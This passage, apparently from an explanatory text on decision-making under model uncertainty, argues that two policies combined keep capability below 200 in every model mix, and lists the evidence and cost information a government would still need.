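Either policy alone could fail completely, but together they keep capability below 200 in every mix. A government could reach this conclusion without knowing which mix is right or how likely each one is. It would still need evidence that each policy changes what it is meant to change, and that no important cause is missing from all the models. It would also need to know what each policy costs, because adopting both wastes money if only one cause is operating.
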